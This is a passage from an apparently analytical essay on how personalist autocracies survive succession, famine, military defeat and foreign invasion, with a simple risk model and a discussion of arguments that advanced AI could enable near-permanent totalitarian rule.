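These findings are compatible, since a regime can survive a dangerous crisis. Insiders all stand to lose if the regime collapses, so they have a strong reason to agree on a successor. A ruler who reaches old age in office has also usually built a fairly stable regime, and the 92% figure excludes the many fragile regimes that fell while their rulers were alive.

A dead ruler's policies may be abandoned even when his regime survives. Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Within a decade of Mao's death, his successors had broken up the communes. Both Communist parties stayed in power but ended some of the worst practices these rulers had imposed. Under personal rule, the leader's death may be the main chance to correct his mistakes.

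AI could make it safer for a ruler to name an heir, because he could watch the heir and everyone the heir met. But it could also make the handover more dangerous. Suppose an automated army obeys only the ruler. If he dies without passing on control, the army has no commander, whereas human generals could agree on a new one. If he arranges for control to pass to his son on his death, the son can gain the army by killing him. Dividing control among several people would make the ruler dependent on a coalition again.

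### North Korea's famine

Kim Il Sung avoided most of these dangers by spending about two decades preparing his son, Kim Jong Il, to succeed him. When Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, North Korea's food supply was failing. The Soviet Union had stopped providing the cheap fuel and other goods that the country's farms needed to produce enough food, and floods in 1995 ruined much of the harvest.

Estimates of deaths in the North Korean famine range from about 240,000 to more than three million. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland put the toll at between 600,000 and one million, or 3% to 5% of the population. They blame the weather but also the government, which had insisted on growing its own food in a mountainous country and cut commercial grain imports once foreign aid began to arrive.

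The North Korean regime survived, despite a new leader, a ruined economy and no superpower to subsidize it. The state gave the capital, the army and officials priority for food, so hunger was worst among people with little power over the state. Starving people spent most of their time looking for food, and some crossed into China. They had no unions, churches or parties through which to organize a revolt. In 1995 the government disbanded an army corps in the northeast, reportedly after discovering a plot, but no coup took place. China and several of North Korea's enemies sent food, and no country invaded.

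### Saddam Hussein after 1991

Saddam Hussein's disaster was a military defeat. Within days of Iraq's expulsion from Kuwait, Shia rebels in the south and Kurds in the north rose against him, and at one point he lost control of 14 of the country's 18 provinces. President George H. W. Bush had called on Iraqis to force Saddam out, but the coalition stopped fighting on 28 February, with its troops still hundreds of kilometres from Baghdad, and let Iraq keep flying helicopters. Saddam used them and the Republican Guard units that had escaped from the war to crush the uprisings, in which tens of thousands of people died.

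The rebellion may have helped keep Saddam's inner circle together. Many of his officers were Sunni Arabs who had reason to resent the war he had lost, but they feared what the rebels would do to them if he fell. Western forces soon protected the Kurds in the north, and United Nations sanctions impoverished the rest of the country. Saddam remained in power for another 12 years, until the United States invaded in 2003 and this time advanced to Baghdad.

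### Idi Amin's defeat

General Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president, Milton Obote, in January 1971. Geddes and colleagues classify his regime as personalist rather than military because he excluded most of the army from decisions. In August 1972 he gave the country's Asian minority 90 days to leave and handed many of their businesses to soldiers and friends, who ruined them. His security forces killed perhaps 300,000 people. He stayed in power through the economic collapse, the killings and several plots against him.

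In October 1978, after mutinies in his army, Amin's troops invaded Tanzania and he claimed a strip of its territory. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, drove them out and then advanced into Uganda with the help of Ugandan exiles. Amin's army fought poorly, and the soldiers Qaddafi sent could not prevent its defeat. Kampala fell in April 1979. Amin escaped abroad and eventually settled in Saudi Arabia, where he died in 2003.

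Amin had survived an economic disaster of his own making, as Kim Jong Il later survived a famine. Amin fell because Nyerere, after first defeating him at the border, decided to go on to the capital. The coalition defeated Saddam far more heavily in 1991 but decided against going on to his capital, and he stayed in power.

Three cases are too few to show how often economic disasters bring autocracies down. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues once concluded from data on many countries that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. But Geddes and colleagues point out that those data counted a dictatorship as over only if a democracy replaced it, so a crisis that swapped one dictator for another would have looked like stability.

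### Foreign armies

A ruler with complete control at home could still lose a war to a foreign power. Foreign intervention accounts for only 5% of the removals in Svolik's count, partly because so many rulers fell in other ways first. If AI had prevented nine in ten of the other removals, foreign intervention would have accounted for more than a third of the remaining removals.

Foreign invasion is an unreliable check because governments act for their own reasons. Nyerere went to war after Amin attacked Tanzania, but a ruler who starves only his own people may never provoke an invasion. Removing a ruler also does not always remove the regime. Iran's regime, for example, outlived Khamenei.

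A ruler can also deter an invasion with nuclear weapons. No country has ever invaded a nuclear-armed state to overthrow its government, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. If AI helped more personalist rulers build nuclear weapons, the weapons would protect them from some of the foreign enemies that have ended such regimes.

### How disasters and security add up

A simple model shows when disasters cancel out the security a ruler gains. Let b be the yearly chance that the regime falls for ordinary reasons, such as a coup unconnected with any disaster. Let e be the number of disasters a year, and k the chance that a disaster is fatal to the regime. Then

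yearly risk of falling = b + e × k,

and the average length of the regime is 1 divided by that risk. The inputs in this table are invented.

| | b | e | k | Average length | Disasters in that time | Share of falls caused by disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler with constraints | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 17 years | 0.7 | 17% |
| Ruler with AI, disasters rarely fatal | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 56 years | 4.4 | 44% |
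| Ruler with AI, disasters often fatal | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 17 years | 1.4 | 83% |

In the second row, AI cuts the ordinary risk to a fifth and doubles the number of disastrous mistakes. The regime still lasts more than three times as long, because it survives nine in ten of those mistakes. In the third row, the ruler is equally safe from insiders and makes as many mistakes, but most of them are fatal, and the regime loses all the extra time it had gained.

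Comparing 4.4 disasters with 0.7 exaggerates the harm to the country, because another regime can follow one that falls after 17 years. If each regime in the first row gave way to a similar one, the country would have about 2.2 disasters in 56 years. The country in the second row has twice as many, all caused by the same regime. The gap would be wider if democracies sometimes replaced the regimes in the first row, as they do after slightly under half of all breakdowns.

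In the model, k is a single number, but the chance that a disaster is fatal depends on the kind of disaster. Suppose six of the eight disasters in a century are famines or economic collapses, and surveillance and an obedient police force make these harmless to the regime. The other two are lost wars, half of which are fatal. With b at 0.01, the regime would last 50 years on average. If AI also reduced b to zero, the regime would last 100 years on average, and only defeat by a foreign enemy could end it.

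The chance that a disaster is fatal probably also changes as a regime ages. If Levitsky and Way are right, a regime that survives its first war becomes harder to bring down, so k falls. But anger might build up over several disasters until even a small one could set off a revolt, in which case k would rise. The model also assumes that AI increases the number of disasters, which might be wrong if accurate forecasts prevented more mistakes than the loss of constraints caused.

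### The argument for near-permanent rule

Some writers, including the economist Bryan Caplan, think a future regime could avoid both foreign enemies and succession. Caplan made this argument in an essay on totalitarianism, meaning rule that tries to control every part of people's lives. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. He admits that this estimate involves a good deal of guesswork.

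Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime lasts if each generation of leaders is as committed as the one before. In an extract he published on Econlib (2005), he says a regime that exists alongside freer countries has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall dangerously far behind. But those leaders may lose their faith when they see how people live elsewhere. A world government would have no outside rivals to keep up with, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant of any alternative. Caplan therefore most fears a technology that solves the problem of succession and a movement towards world government.

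Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could be such a technology. They argue that AI could preserve a detailed record of what an institution is meant to achieve, keep carrying out those intentions, and prevent anyone from disrupting them. The past causes of instability they consider include foreign intervention and the ageing and death of leaders.

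Before writing, people could pass on their aims only by word of mouth, and the next generation changed them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI could preserve whole minds. One method would be whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain, though nobody can yet emulate a human one. Centuries after a dictator's death, his emulation could then answer questions about what he would have wanted. If a preserved Stalin had still commanded an obedient army, Khrushchev could not have dismantled his system so easily.

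Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that advanced AI would forecast events much better than people can, so those in power would be less likely to lose it by mistake. If defence also became permanently easier than attack, each power could hold what it had indefinitely. In the model, better forecasts reduce e, stronger defences reduce k, and never needing a successor reduces b.

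### What stands in the way

To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of falling of about 0.07%. The survival record of revolutionary regimes, which are far more durable than most, implies a yearly risk about sixteen times as high. A ruler who had eliminated every domestic danger but still had a 1% chance each year of losing a fatal war would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

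He would therefore have to deal with other countries first. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, points out that a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world, through conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Each step is hard, and rivals who saw the attempt coming would have strong reasons to stop it. A sudden lead in AI might let one state win before the others could respond, but that state would have to keep its lead long enough to disarm several nuclear powers.

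Preserving a ruler's aims is also harder than preserving a file. In 1957 Mao promised that China would overtake Britain in steel production within 15 years. An AI system with that goal would have had to decide what to do after China succeeded, and Mao's writings would have supported several answers. A simulation of his mind could say which he preferred, but its views might change as it learned about a world he had never seen. Engineers could prevent this by restoring the original copy every year, but each restored copy would know nothing that had happened since Mao died in 1976.

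An AI system that carried out those aims might drift from them for the same reason. People do not seem to keep their values separate from the rest of their thinking, and new experiences can change both. If advanced AI works in a similar way, a regime would have to choose between a system that keeps learning but whose goals may change, and one that keeps its goals but whose knowledge of the world it governs gradually becomes outdated. If developers learn to build systems whose goals stay fixed while their knowledge grows, this objection largely disappears.

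A regime that nobody can change cannot easily correct an error in its original instructions. It might survive that error for a very long time if only its subjects suffer, as in North Korea. But an error about a nuclear rival or a new disease could destroy the regime along with everyone else, however tightly it controlled the population.

Caplan's condition that a regime have no outside rivals may be stricter than necessary. He argues that rivals undermine a totalitarian state partly because they are freer and richer, which shows its future leaders that another way of life is possible. Several autocracies using the same technology might compete for territory for centuries without giving one another's leaders such an example. They could still destroy one another in a war, but if they stayed at peace, they would not face one of the pressures that helped change the Soviet Union.
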